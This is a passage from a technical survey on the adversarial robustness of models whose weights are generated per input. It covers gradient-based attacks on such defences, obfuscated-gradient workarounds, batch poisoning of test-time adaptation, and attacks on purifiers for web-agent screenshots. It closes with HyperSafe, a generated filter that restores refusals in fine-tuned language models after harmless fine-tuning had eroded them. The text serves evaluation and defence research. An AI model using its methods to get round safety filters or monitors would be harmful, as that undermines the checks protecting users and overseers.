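This threat differs from the one classifiers face. People who don't want a model to imitate their photographs or paintings can make small alterations to the images that spoil any model fine-tuned on them. Zhu and Huang treat these alterations as attacks because someone could also use them to disrupt legitimate fine-tuning. A defence against them also helps people train on pictures that the owners tried to protect.

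Zhu and Huang trained LoRD on 1,000 images and copies altered by a two-step attack, then fine-tuned it on images altered by a stronger published attack. They scored the images it generated with FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. Lower is better.

| Test images | No defence | One adapter trained on both kinds of image | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 154.2 | 146.7 | 100.7 |
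| Faces (VGGFace2) | 182.8 | 152.5 | 137.9 |
| Landscapes | 133.3 | 150.1 | 95.3 |

LoRD did best on all three, and it also handled an attack it had not trained on. Datta did not test Learn2Weight on unseen attacks. But unlike the single adapter, LoRD has both an extra matrix and a λ that responds to the input, and either could account for the gain. Holding λ constant would separate their effects. The result is also weak evidence about classification, because the altered images appear only during fine-tuning. When the finished model generates an image from a text prompt, there is no altered image for λ to detect.

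### Fresh classifiers drawn from noise

A generator that reads random noise could protect a model if an attack built on one of its classifiers fails on the next.

In *Generating Neural Networks With Neural Networks*, Deutsch (2018) trained a generator that turns 300 random numbers into all 20,018 weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier. The loss rewards both accuracy and variety among the classifiers. Since rescaling a hidden unit's weights can leave a network's behaviour unchanged, the method converts each classifier to a standard scale before measuring variety, so that such differences don't count.

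Deutsch then drew one classifier, built one-step attacks against it, and tested the altered images on a vote of 100 newly drawn classifiers. The attacks fooled the vote less often than they fooled the original classifier. However, this compares a white-box attack on one classifier with a transfer attack on a hundred others. Attacks usually weaken when they transfer, so part of the gap would have appeared with any other digit classifier. Testing the same images on one new draw would have shown how much the voting added.

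*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete defence built on this principle for a car's traffic-sign reader. Its generator produces a new group of classifiers for every video frame, and takes about 10 milliseconds to produce 100 on a small onboard computer. An earlier system that retrained its classifiers needed 45 minutes for 20. If too few of the classifiers agree on a sign, Sardino passes the image to a human operator. The generated classifiers scored between 94.6% and 96.9% on unaltered German traffic signs, compared with 96.6% for one trained in the ordinary way.

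Song and colleagues tested the defence by training a substitute classifier on the same data and building four kinds of attack against that substitute. Two tailor the alteration to each image, and two use the same alteration for every image. A defence succeeds if the altered image does not mislead it. The Sardino figures are for settings at which about 2% of unaltered images would also go to the operator.

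| Attack | Images on which it fooled the substitute | Defended by adversarial training | Defended by Sardino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 97.4% | 35.7% | 96.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's optimised attack | 100% | 25% | 97.5% |
| One faint pattern for all images | 45% | 85% | 91.5% |
| One visible patch for all images | 33.1% | 68% | 88.2% |

The Sardino column counts every image sent to the operator as a success, because Song and colleagues assume that a person always reads the sign correctly. This gives Sardino an advantage over a classifier that has to answer by itself. The adversarially trained classifier did surprisingly badly, since such classifiers normally resist transferred attacks well. It may have been poorly trained, or the alterations may have been large.

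When the attacker had the exact group of classifiers in use, the attack succeeded 52% of the time at a setting with 1.1% false alarms, and 37% of the time at a setting with 5.2%. Sardino did much better against an attacker who had the generator but not the current classifiers, and so built attacks on a different group from the same generator. Its protection comes mainly from replacing the classifiers before anyone can copy them, which is what Song and colleagues designed it to do. They exclude attackers who have already broken into the car's computer. The weights never depend on the image, so these results are not evidence that a generator can repair an image.

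### Random noise as a control

A defender can vary a network's weights without a hypernetwork by adding random numbers to them, and any learned update ought to do better than that.

Random changes can work well against some attacks. Many attacks look for the smallest alteration that changes the answer, so the altered image ends up just across the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance may push it back. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) used such attacks to reduce a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.56% to 0%. Disturbing the altered images before classifying them restored accuracy to about 85%. Random noise, coarser colours and compression worked about equally well, and the size of the disturbance mattered much more than its kind.

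This recovery failed against stronger attacks. If an attacker pushes the image further past the boundary, the random disturbance is too small to bring it back. Attackers who accounted for the disturbance and took enough steps brought accuracy back to 0%. A weight update that undoes a minimal attack may therefore do no more than a random disturbance would.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also added noise directly to the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected clean accuracy and gave no robustness. At 0.02, it reduced accuracy to chance unless the network had been trained with the noise. Training with noise at 0.07 gave some robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Noise on the features inside the network worked considerably better than noise on the weights. They attribute this to the features being more numerous and more spread out, which leaves room for more variation. Against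 one strong attack, combining weight noise with adversarial training worked about as well as adversarial training alone, and slightly better on heavily altered images.

Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, made a similar comparison on a much larger network, VGG19, using 35,104 ImageNet images that it classified correctly. They built six kinds of attack against the undefended network. Adding noise to the image gave the best results overall. Perturbing the weights was as accurate only when many perturbed copies of the network voted, which took much more computation. The attacks used the network's weights but did not account for the noise, so all these defences probably looked stronger than they were.

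Song and colleagues compared Sardino with retrained classifiers and an earlier generator, but not with a single classifier with randomly perturbed weights. Learn2Weight could be tested against a similar control by replacing its generator with random updates of the same size. Datta's one-step attack doesn't look for the smallest alteration, so random updates might well fail to defend against it, which would strengthen the case for learned updates.

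### One specialist for each type of attack

A network that adversarial training has protected against one kind of alteration can remain vulnerable to another. An ℓ∞ limit allows small changes to every pixel, while an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total size of the changes, allows large changes to a few pixels. *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains one specialist each for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Each specialist has its own hypernetwork, which builds the classifier's filters in blocks from learned descriptions of the layers, much like the static hypernetwork of Ha and colleagues. The system, called PSAT, runs every image through all three specialists and gives the answer with the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident one.

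Each specialist's weights stay fixed after training, and only the choice of specialist depends on the image. PSAT is therefore a small mixture of experts, a model that selects among several networks for each input. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 23.5 |
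| Adversarial, ℓ∞ only | 84.9 | 42.8 | 54.0 | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ1 only | 90.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 78.1 | 23.5 |
| Best single network for all three | 77.9 | 41.4 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 23.6 |
| PSAT | 82.3 | 40.3 | 60.3 | 68.1 | 4.9 |

PSAT is slightly worse than the best single network on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but better on ℓ1 attacks and clean images. Gong and colleagues combine these results into one score, which is 58.0 for PSAT and 56.8 for the single network. The printed figures show that this score includes clean accuracy, which accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.2-point lead.

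Three specialists trained without hypernetworks scored 59.7 with 70.6 million weights. So the robustness comes from the specialists, and generating their weights lowers the score by 1.7 points while shrinking the model to about one-fourteenth the size. The smaller size is useful on a small device, but it has nothing to do with responding to an attack.

Choosing the most confident answer also looks risky. When Gong and colleagues added an ordinary classifier to the three specialists, clean accuracy rose to 90.2%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 40.3% to zero. They suggest that the ordinary classifier was confidently wrong about the altered images, so its answers were chosen. PSAT's ℓ1 specialist has the same weakness, with only 0.02% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack on its own, so an attacker could try to make it confidently wrong.

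The attacks in the paper also seem to have missed the worst cases. One attack was supposed to pick the most damaging of the three types of alteration for each image, so it should have left accuracy no higher than the ℓ∞ attack alone did. Instead, it left PSAT with 40.8% accuracy, which is higher.

### One adapter for each defence

In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) give the generator a label for a training method instead of an attack. Their system, HyperAT, starts with a large pretrained image classifier and four published variants of adversarial training. For each batch of images, it picks one variant at random, and a shared hypernetwork produces LoRA adapters from learned descriptions of the variant, the layer and the position within the layer. After training, Lv and colleagues average the four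 sets of adapters into one. A second version, HyperAT+, learns how much each set contributes. In both versions, the finished model uses the same weights for every image.

Lv and colleagues tested the models with AutoAttack at the usual 8/255 limit, so their results are much easier to compare with other work than the results above. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. DKL is the most recent of the four variants.

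| Model | Clean | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DKL, all weights trained | 85.1 | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| DKL, one plain LoRA adapter | 83.5 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| Four separately trained adapters, averaged | 88.8 | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| HyperAT | 85.5 | 53.9 | 50.3 |
| HyperAT+ | 86.0 | 54.7 | 50.5 |

The paper emphasises that HyperAT is more robust than a model with all its weights retrained. But a single plain LoRA adapter, trained with the best of the four methods and no hypernetwork, was just as robust. It differed from HyperAT+ by only 0.1 points, well within the half-point or so that chance alone would typically shift a score on 10,000 test images. HyperAT+ was 2.5 points more accurate on clean images, a real but modest gain.

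Sharing a hypernetwork did help with merging adapters. Averaging four separately trained adapters gave only 46.7%, probably because they combine less well than those from a shared hypernetwork. HyperAT+ also beat the best fully trained model by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.4 points on an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, but the two were level on CIFAR-10 with a larger main network.

### Against the best static models

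HyperAT+ scores 50.5%, below the 53.4% average of the RobustBench models that Bunzel analysed. It trails the most robust of them by about 25 points under attack and about 8 points on clean images. The leading models probably had far more training data and computation, so the gap doesn't measure what a hypernetwork adds. The comparison with the plain LoRA adapter measures that, and it shows no gain in robustness.

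The masks of Sun and colleagues cannot be placed on this scale, because the team published them in 2017, three years before AutoAttack, and tested them on its own selection of ImageNet images. The team also never trained the masks on adversarial examples, since one attraction of the method was avoiding that extra computation. A fairer test would give a masked network and an ordinary one the same adversarial training, then attack both with the masks held constant and with the full gradient. If the masked network were still more robust, the masks would be adding robustness that adversarial training alone does not provide.

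## What happens when the attacker knows about the weight generator?

An attacker who knows that a model generates its weights from the input can attack the generator as well as the main network. Datta's attacker could not do this because the substitute model had no generator. We need the gradient of the complete system to see what that attack leaves out.

### The gradient of a network with generated weights

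The complete system computes F(x) = f(x; w), where w = θ + h(x). Suppose the attacker changes x by a small δ. The main network receives a different input, which changes the output by about (∂f/∂x)·δ. The generator also receives a different input, so the weights change by about (∂h/∂x)·δ, and that changes the output by a further (∂f/∂θ)(∂h/∂x)·δ. The full gradient is therefore

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂θ)(∂h/∂x)

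where the derivatives of f are those at the generated weights w. The term ∂f/∂x is the direct term, the only one a static model has. The rest is the generator term.

The table of derivatives ∂h/∂x has a row for each generated number and a column for each input value. For a CIFAR-10 image and one rank-8 adapter of 65,536 numbers, that is about 201 million entries. An attacker doesn't need to compute the table, because one backward pass through the generator gives the product of the table and the loss gradient with respect to the generated numbers. Training a generator on the main network's loss uses almost the same calculation, so anyone who can train such a generator can also attack it.

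An attack on f(x; θ) with the generator removed tests a different model from the one in use. Attackers can also run the generator but treat its output as a constant when they compute the gradient. This is a valid attack on the real system, but it uses only the direct term of the gradient.

### A worked attack on the review classifier

The review classifier introduced at the start computes the score x1(1 − 2·x2), where x1 is how unpredictable the product is and x2 is how much it resembles a car. A mildly unpredictable product that is closer to a novel than to a car, at (0.2, 0.4), scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a favourable review. The attacker wants a negative score and can move each coordinate by up to 0.15.

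The direct term equals the generated weights at this point, (0.2, 0). The main network's output changes by x1 for each unit of its first weight, and that weight falls by 2 for each unit of x2, so the generator term is (0, −2·x1) = (0, −0.4). The full gradient is the sum of the two terms, (0.2, −0.4). To lower the score, the attacker decreases x1 and increases x2.

| Attack | Point reached | Score |
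|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.04 |
| Direct term only | (0.05, 0.4) | 0.01 |
| Both terms | (0.05, 0.55) | −0.005 |
| Worst case for the static weights (1, 0) | x1 = 0.05, any x2 | 0.05 |

An attacker who uses only the direct term has no reason to move x2. Recomputing the weights at (0.05, 0.4) doesn't help, because they depend only on x2, which hasn't changed. An attacker who keeps treating the weights as constant therefore stays at a score of 0.01 and concludes that the model is safe. An attacker who uses both terms changes the model's answer in a single step. The static model ignores x2 and keeps a positive score, so the generator makes x2 a new direction of attack.

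Even the step that uses both terms misses the worst case. At (0.05, 0.55) the generated weight is −0.1, so raising x1 now lowers the score. An attacker who recomputes the gradient and continues reaches (0.35, 0.55), where the score is −0.035. The single step had moved x1 the wrong way. One-step attacks such as Datta's can do this on any model, and it is more likely when the weights change as the input moves.

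### When the gradient is a poor guide

The full gradient worked better in this example, but the attack that held the masks constant was much stronger against the masks of Sun and colleagues. A defence whose gradient is missing, random or misleading can make harmful alterations hard to find without eliminating them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. Gradients can be shattered, meaning missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. They can be stochastic, changing from run to run because the defence uses random numbers. They can also vanish or explode, shrinking towards zero or growing extremely large over a long chain of computation. Learn2Weight's generator may well have this last problem if it emits one weight at a time, since each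 output would depend on thousands of earlier ones.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

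They list five warning signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

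Researchers have since used the list as a test, which a defence passes if it shows none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because a defence can pass and still hide its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

### Approximate gradients and averages

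Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that shatter gradients. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the output, but replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying it, and a toy classifier answers "cat" when the rounded value is at least 0.5. A pixel at 0.52 rounds to 0.5. A tiny change has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack stops. But rounding barely changes the value, so the attacker can compute the gradient as though rounding left the value unchanged, with a slope of 1. The attack then keeps lowering the pixel, and at 0.42 it rounds to 0.4 and the answer changes. This method, BPDA, usually takes more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because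 each step is slightly wrong. Using the smooth approximation to compute the classifier's output as well works much worse, or not at all.

BPDA is useful for weight generators that make hard choices. MoEGen's router picks two codes out of eight, and a small change to the prompt usually doesn't change the choice, so the gradient for that step is zero. An attacker could keep the hard choice when running the model and use a smooth blend of all eight codes for the gradient. Athalye and colleagues add that BPDA can also give a better gradient for a network that is already differentiable. Holding the masks constant is an example, since it replaces the mask network with a constant function on the backward pass.

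Against a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 0.1, but random weights make a single measurement vary with a standard deviation of 1. One measurement has the wrong sign 46% of the time, while the average of 200 measurements has the wrong sign about 8% of the time.

### Nine adaptive defences, tested again

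In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal and colleagues applied these techniques to nine published defences that do extra computation on each image during use. The first two in the table adjust the model's internal values, and the other seven adjust the image before classifying it. The tests used CIFAR-10 with the usual 8/255 limit, except for the second defence, which was tested at 2/255. The accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the same classifier's robust accuracy without the extra computation.

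| What the defence does for each image | Time per prediction, against the static model | Original attack | Stronger attack | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a layer that settles towards a stable state | 2× | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Corrects the activations of each layer | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Moves the image to raise the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
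| Makes transformed copies of the image get matching answers | 518× | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Takes one step towards what a detector rates as unaltered | 4× | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Takes ten steps towards what a detector rates as unaltered | 40× | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Adjusts the image to suit a self-supervised task | 407× | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

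Every defence had lower accuracy than in its original test. In five cases the static model was already robust, and none of those defences improved on it. Four made it less robust, three of them by two points or less. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so only the drop from 49.3% to 43.8% is clearly larger than chance would explain. The defence that adds noise and then removes it gained the most over its static model, but it still scored well below ordinary adversarial training.

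None of the nine defences has a trained generator that outputs weights, but the one that corrects activations is similar. It adds an offset to each layer's output, much like giving the layer new biases for that image. Its designers had reported 50% robust accuracy and argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% when they repeated the original kind of attack. They then ran the defence, kept the offsets it had found and took the gradient of the final pass only. This reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a better optimiser reduced it to 5.6%. So an attacker who knows the offsets can reduce accuracy without working out how the defence computed them.

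For the noise-removing defence, the approximate gradient gave the weaker attack. The original evaluation used BPDA, which approximates the gradient by treating the whole cleaning process as if it left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues used the real gradient instead, averaged over 200 random draws, and accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%. Both this result and the one for the activation offsets came from choosing the gradient to suit the defence, and there was no way to know in advance which gradient would be better.

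### How weak tests produced good scores

Several of the original tests built attacks on the static model and transferred them to the defended one. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, isn't designed for this because it returns the original image when it fails to fool the static model. If the static model is robust, most of the transferred images are therefore unmodified. For the layer that settles towards a stable state, accuracy on 1,000 images was 60.9% when AutoAttack's images were transferred. It fell to 52.2% when the highest-loss version of each image was transferred, whether or not it had fooled the static model.

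The defence that raises confidence in the classifier's first answer doesn't change that answer, so in principle it has no effect on which images fool the classifier. But it flattens the loss, which removes a signal that most attacks rely on. An attack that uses only the predicted label is unaffected, and it left the defended and static models with the same accuracy, 66.6%.

A defence can also look good because the static model it starts from is poor. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the ten-step detector defence raised a static model's robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack reduced it to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues obtained more than 40% with standard adversarial training and no defence during use.

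All nine defences use iterative procedures, though one takes only a single step. A one-pass weight generator is simpler. If it makes no discrete choices, it is differentiable, so the attacker can get its exact gradient with one extra backward pass. The same amount of computation also allows much more thorough testing than it would for a defence that takes 518 times as long as a static model. The study is therefore a warning about how such defences tend to be tested, but it doesn't directly refute generated weights.

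The single-step defence is the closest parallel to a one-pass weight generator because it is fully differentiable. Its designers had tested it with attacks transferred from other models. When Croce and colleagues computed the gradient through the extra step, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 12.6%. A one-pass generator is just as vulnerable to this attack.

### Models that learn from the test inputs

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies several defences that update the model's weights by training on the inputs they receive. Attacking them is awkward because the model trains on the attack inputs too, so its weights are no longer the ones the attack was built for. A weight generator poses a milder version of the same problem.

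The attack works in rounds. The attacker alters images to fool the current model, runs a copy of the defence on them to see what model it produces, and attacks that model next. In the stronger version, each new set of images has to fool all the models from earlier rounds at once, because images that fool many related models are likely to fool the next one too.

The defence most similar to predicting weights for each input is called runtime masking and cleansing. For each test image, it finds the most similar images in a store of adversarial training examples and trains the network on them before classifying the image. With an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 93.1% on clean images and 94.2% on transferred AutoAttack images, but the attack in rounds reduced it to 8.0%. With an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy fell from 71.7% under a transferred attack to 39.6%, lower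 than the 44.3% the same classifier kept without the defence.

Another defence, DENT, works much like Tent but adapts to each image separately, starting from the original model every time. Its designers had reported gains of more than 20 points over adversarially trained models. Chen and colleagues tested it on seven such models and found gains of at most 2.4 points, and a small loss on one. One model with 58.0% robust accuracy without DENT scored 78.8% with it in the original kind of test, but 59.3% under the strongest new attack. A transferred attack was enough to show how small the gains were, once it aimed for highly confident mistakes. The scores without DENT came from AutoAttack and the scores with it came from other attacks, so gains this small may only reflect the difference between attacks.

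Chen and colleagues did improve robustness by retraining a network from scratch, with adversarial training, each time a new batch arrived. The training used random numbers drawn after the attacker had committed to the images. Accuracy under the strongest attack was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for a single adversarially trained network. The attacker could practise on ten similar networks but had no access to the one that would classify the images. As with Sardino's replacement classifiers, the protection seems to come from the secret random numbers, which a generator that reads only x does not have.

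### Poisoned batches

Adapting to a batch creates another risk, because one person's input can change the weights the model uses for someone else's. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can exploit this without changing the victim's image.

Many adaptation methods recompute the batch normalisation statistics from the incoming images. They subtract the batch's mean from each feature, then divide by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose the victim's image has a feature value of 2 in a batch with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the normalised value is 1. If the attacker's images raise the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 2, the normalised value becomes −0.5. The victim's image hasn't changed, but later layers receive a feature with the opposite sign.

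Wu and colleagues attacked six adaptation methods using batches of 200 corrupted ImageNet images. In each trial they chose an unaltered image and a wrong label for it at random, then optimised a few malicious images to make the network give the unaltered image that label. Five malicious images succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials, depending on the method, and ten succeeded in at least 92.8%. In another version of the attack, which targeted all the other images in the batch, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on those images from 47.8% to 79.0% for the method that only recomputes statistics.

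Starting from an adversarially trained model and mixing the batch's statistics with those from training both helped. Together they cut the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images to about 20% with little loss of accuracy, though attacks using more malicious images could still succeed.

The attacker in these experiments knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that this is too much access to assume when the weights are constantly changing, and proposes tests with less. Attacks may still work with less access, however. According to *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), an attack called TePA builds its poisoned inputs on a substitute model, and these inputs work against several adaptation methods.

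Wu and colleagues point out that methods that adapt to one sample at a time avoid this risk. A generator that reads one input at a time also avoids it, but one that reads a group of inputs does not. For example, the hypernetwork of Reid and colleagues reads 16 images from a new domain, and anyone who can supply some of them may be able to influence every later prediction in that domain. The same applies to Learn2Weight if it reads a whole collection of reviews at once, as in its pseudocode.

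### Classifiers that read weights

Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, studied a system in which an optimiser fits a small network to each image. The network takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness. Most of its weights are the same for all images, but 512 numbers are specific to each one, and a classifier reads those numbers instead of the picture. An attacker can change only the picture, so the attack has to pass through the fitting process, just as an attack on a weight generator has to pass through the generator.

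The classifiers seemed robust even without adversarial training. On MNIST with a perturbation limit of 4/256, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 94.9% when the attacker used the exact gradient through all ten fitting steps. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, it fell from 89.1% to 79.1%. But attacks that followed the gradient through only part of the fitting usually lowered accuracy more, which suggested that the exact gradient was a poor way to find strong attacks.

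Shor and colleagues then used BPDA, replacing the fitting process with the identity on the backward pass. Accuracy at the same limit fell to 9.5% on MNIST, about the same as guessing, and to 16.7% on Fashion-MNIST. They conclude that the fitting process had hidden the gradients and that harmful alterations existed all along. The BPDA result deserves a second check, because the damage hardly depended on the size of the change: raising the limit eightfold lowered MNIST accuracy only from 9.5% to 7.6%. Despite these low accuracies, Shor and colleagues (2026) call these classifiers "inherently robust to adversarial attacks" in the abstract of the journal version.

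They also found that classifying an image took 1.5 seconds and attacking it for 100 steps took 150 seconds. This slowness only delays an attacker who needs a few images, and it equally discourages people from testing the defence properly.

### Recent tests of image purifiers

The same cycle has continued with purifiers based on diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then use an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack with it. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) deals with the vanishing gradients of this long cleaning process. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the robust accuracy of such defences by more than 20 points compared with earlier attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues later traced much of the remaining robustness to faulty gradients and to tests that ran the random purifier only once per image. Defences that took a majority vote over several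 runs also failed.

*TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues, reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This score isn't comparable with AutoAttack scores because DiffBreak makes smooth, natural-looking changes that don't keep to the usual limit on each pixel. *TARO*'s own method, which optimises each image during use, was considerably more accurate under the same attack. In the paper's tests, it also withstood images built against one of the standard purifiers. Other researchers haven't yet attacked it as thoroughly as they attacked the older purifiers.

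More designers now attack their own defences. *ATAC* (2025) describes a correction for CLIP that switches on when a measure of disturbance passes a threshold. One of the paper's adaptive attacks, Lure, raises that measure to switch on the correction, while also trying to make the corrected system give the wrong answer. An attacker could similarly target LoRD, the adapter defence whose repair strength λ depends on the image, by pushing λ to an unhelpful value.

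*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) checks its attack more thoroughly. The paper tests purifiers for images of web pages that an AI agent uses to make decisions. The attacker takes exact gradients through every cleaning step, averages over the random noise and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. To check whether the attack had finished, the researchers continued it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a fresh restart. One purifier lost a further 2.5 points of accuracy and another lost 15.0. They also raised the limit on pixel changes to 128/255, which lets an attacker turn any page a uniform grey and leave the agent to guess. Accuracy fell to 30% and 35% on a sample of ten pages. Unless guessing gives about the same accuracy, the attack was still failing to find the most damaging changes.

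The attack code itself can make robustness results misleading. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists mismatched models, unverified implementations and unequal computing budgets as common reasons for misleading results. Its benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks by how close they come to the best known result, so that testers can choose a reliable one.

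### What a fair test needs

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still consider adaptive defences worth pursuing. An adaptive defence can use information about the particular input that a static model never had during training. They also suggest that its extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to spend even more. Their recommendations, together with the results above, suggest the following tests for a model with input-conditioned weights:

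1. Attack the static model f(x; θ) and other available models, then run the altered inputs through the complete system. Keep the input with the highest loss even if it didn't fool the substitute.
2. Attack the complete system with the gradient through both the main network and the generator, using many steps, several restarts and more than one loss function.
3. Repeat the attack with the generated weights held constant within each step and recomputed before the next. If the generator makes hard choices, also try smooth approximations of them.
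4. If the generator uses random numbers, average the gradient over many draws. Then fix the random numbers and test again, to separate the benefit of randomness from the benefit of adapting to the input.
5. Use attacks that need no gradients, including one that uses only the predicted label, on both the complete system and the static model.
6. Design an attack on the generator's own mechanism, such as one that makes a router choose the wrong adapter.
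7. Run the attacks for longer and with larger limits, until extra steps stop helping and accuracy falls to the level of guessing.
8. Count an input as correctly handled only if the model withstands every attack on it. Report clean accuracy and running time, and compare them with those of a static model that had the same training data and adversarial training.

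## Can generated weights keep language models safe?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo much of that training. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning with LoRA on entirely harmless data could raise a model's rate of harmful answers from under 5% to over 40%. This may be because safety training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer, so a small weight change that makes the model start its answer helpfully could be enough to lose the refusal.

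How much fine-tuning harms a model's safety depends on the data. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. After fine-tuning on news classification the rate was 0.8%, and after fine-tuning on OpenHermes, a collection of general instructions, it was 85.6%.

Different users may also need different rules. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a commercial service whose policies depend on a user's location, preferences and age. Eight policies that can each be on or off make 256 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. A weight generator could help with both problems, because it can produce weights for a new model or a new list of policies without further training.

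### A safety network for each fine-tuned model

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model's weights alone and generates a second, much smaller network to watch its prompts:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on 50 calibration prompts from its own field and average its activations at each layer.
2. Feed the averages to a hypernetwork of about 230 million weights, which outputs the weights of a side network 3–4% as large as the main model.
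3. For each prompt that a user sends, let the side network read the main model's activations and output a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful).
4. Return a refusal if the score is above 0.5. Otherwise, let the fine-tuned model answer as usual.

The first two steps happen once per model. To train the hypernetwork, Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on 22 datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge, and trained a side network for each copy. All the side networks started from the same random weights, which makes their trained weights easier to predict. The hypernetwork then learned from three losses:

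L = L_recon + 10·L_cls + 5·L_func

L_recon is the squared distance between the generated weights and those of the trained side network. L_cls measures how well the generated network separates harmful prompts from safe ones on the calibration set, and L_func measures the same on prompts outside the hypernetwork's input. The method therefore trains the hypernetwork both to copy the trained weights and to generate weights that classify prompts correctly.

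In each of three rounds, they trained the hypernetwork on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on the other four. The table averages the results over the 12 held-out models. OneShot, a competing method, repairs a model by fine-tuning it on a single safety example.

| Main model | Measure (%) | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | OneShot | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Task accuracy | 47.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 |
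| LLaMA-3-8B | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.2 | 23.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.0 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Task accuracy | 53.4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | Harmful answers, AdvBench | 0.6 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.7 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 0.1 |

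The rate of harmful answers stayed below 1% for every held-out model, and average accuracy fell by less than a point. LLaMA had larger losses on two tasks: 3.5 points on news classification and 3.4 on the instruction set Dolly. HyperSafe also refused more than the original models, so it acts as a stricter filter and does more than restore what fine-tuning removed. Aliev and colleagues did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, where a strict filter would reduce usefulness the most.

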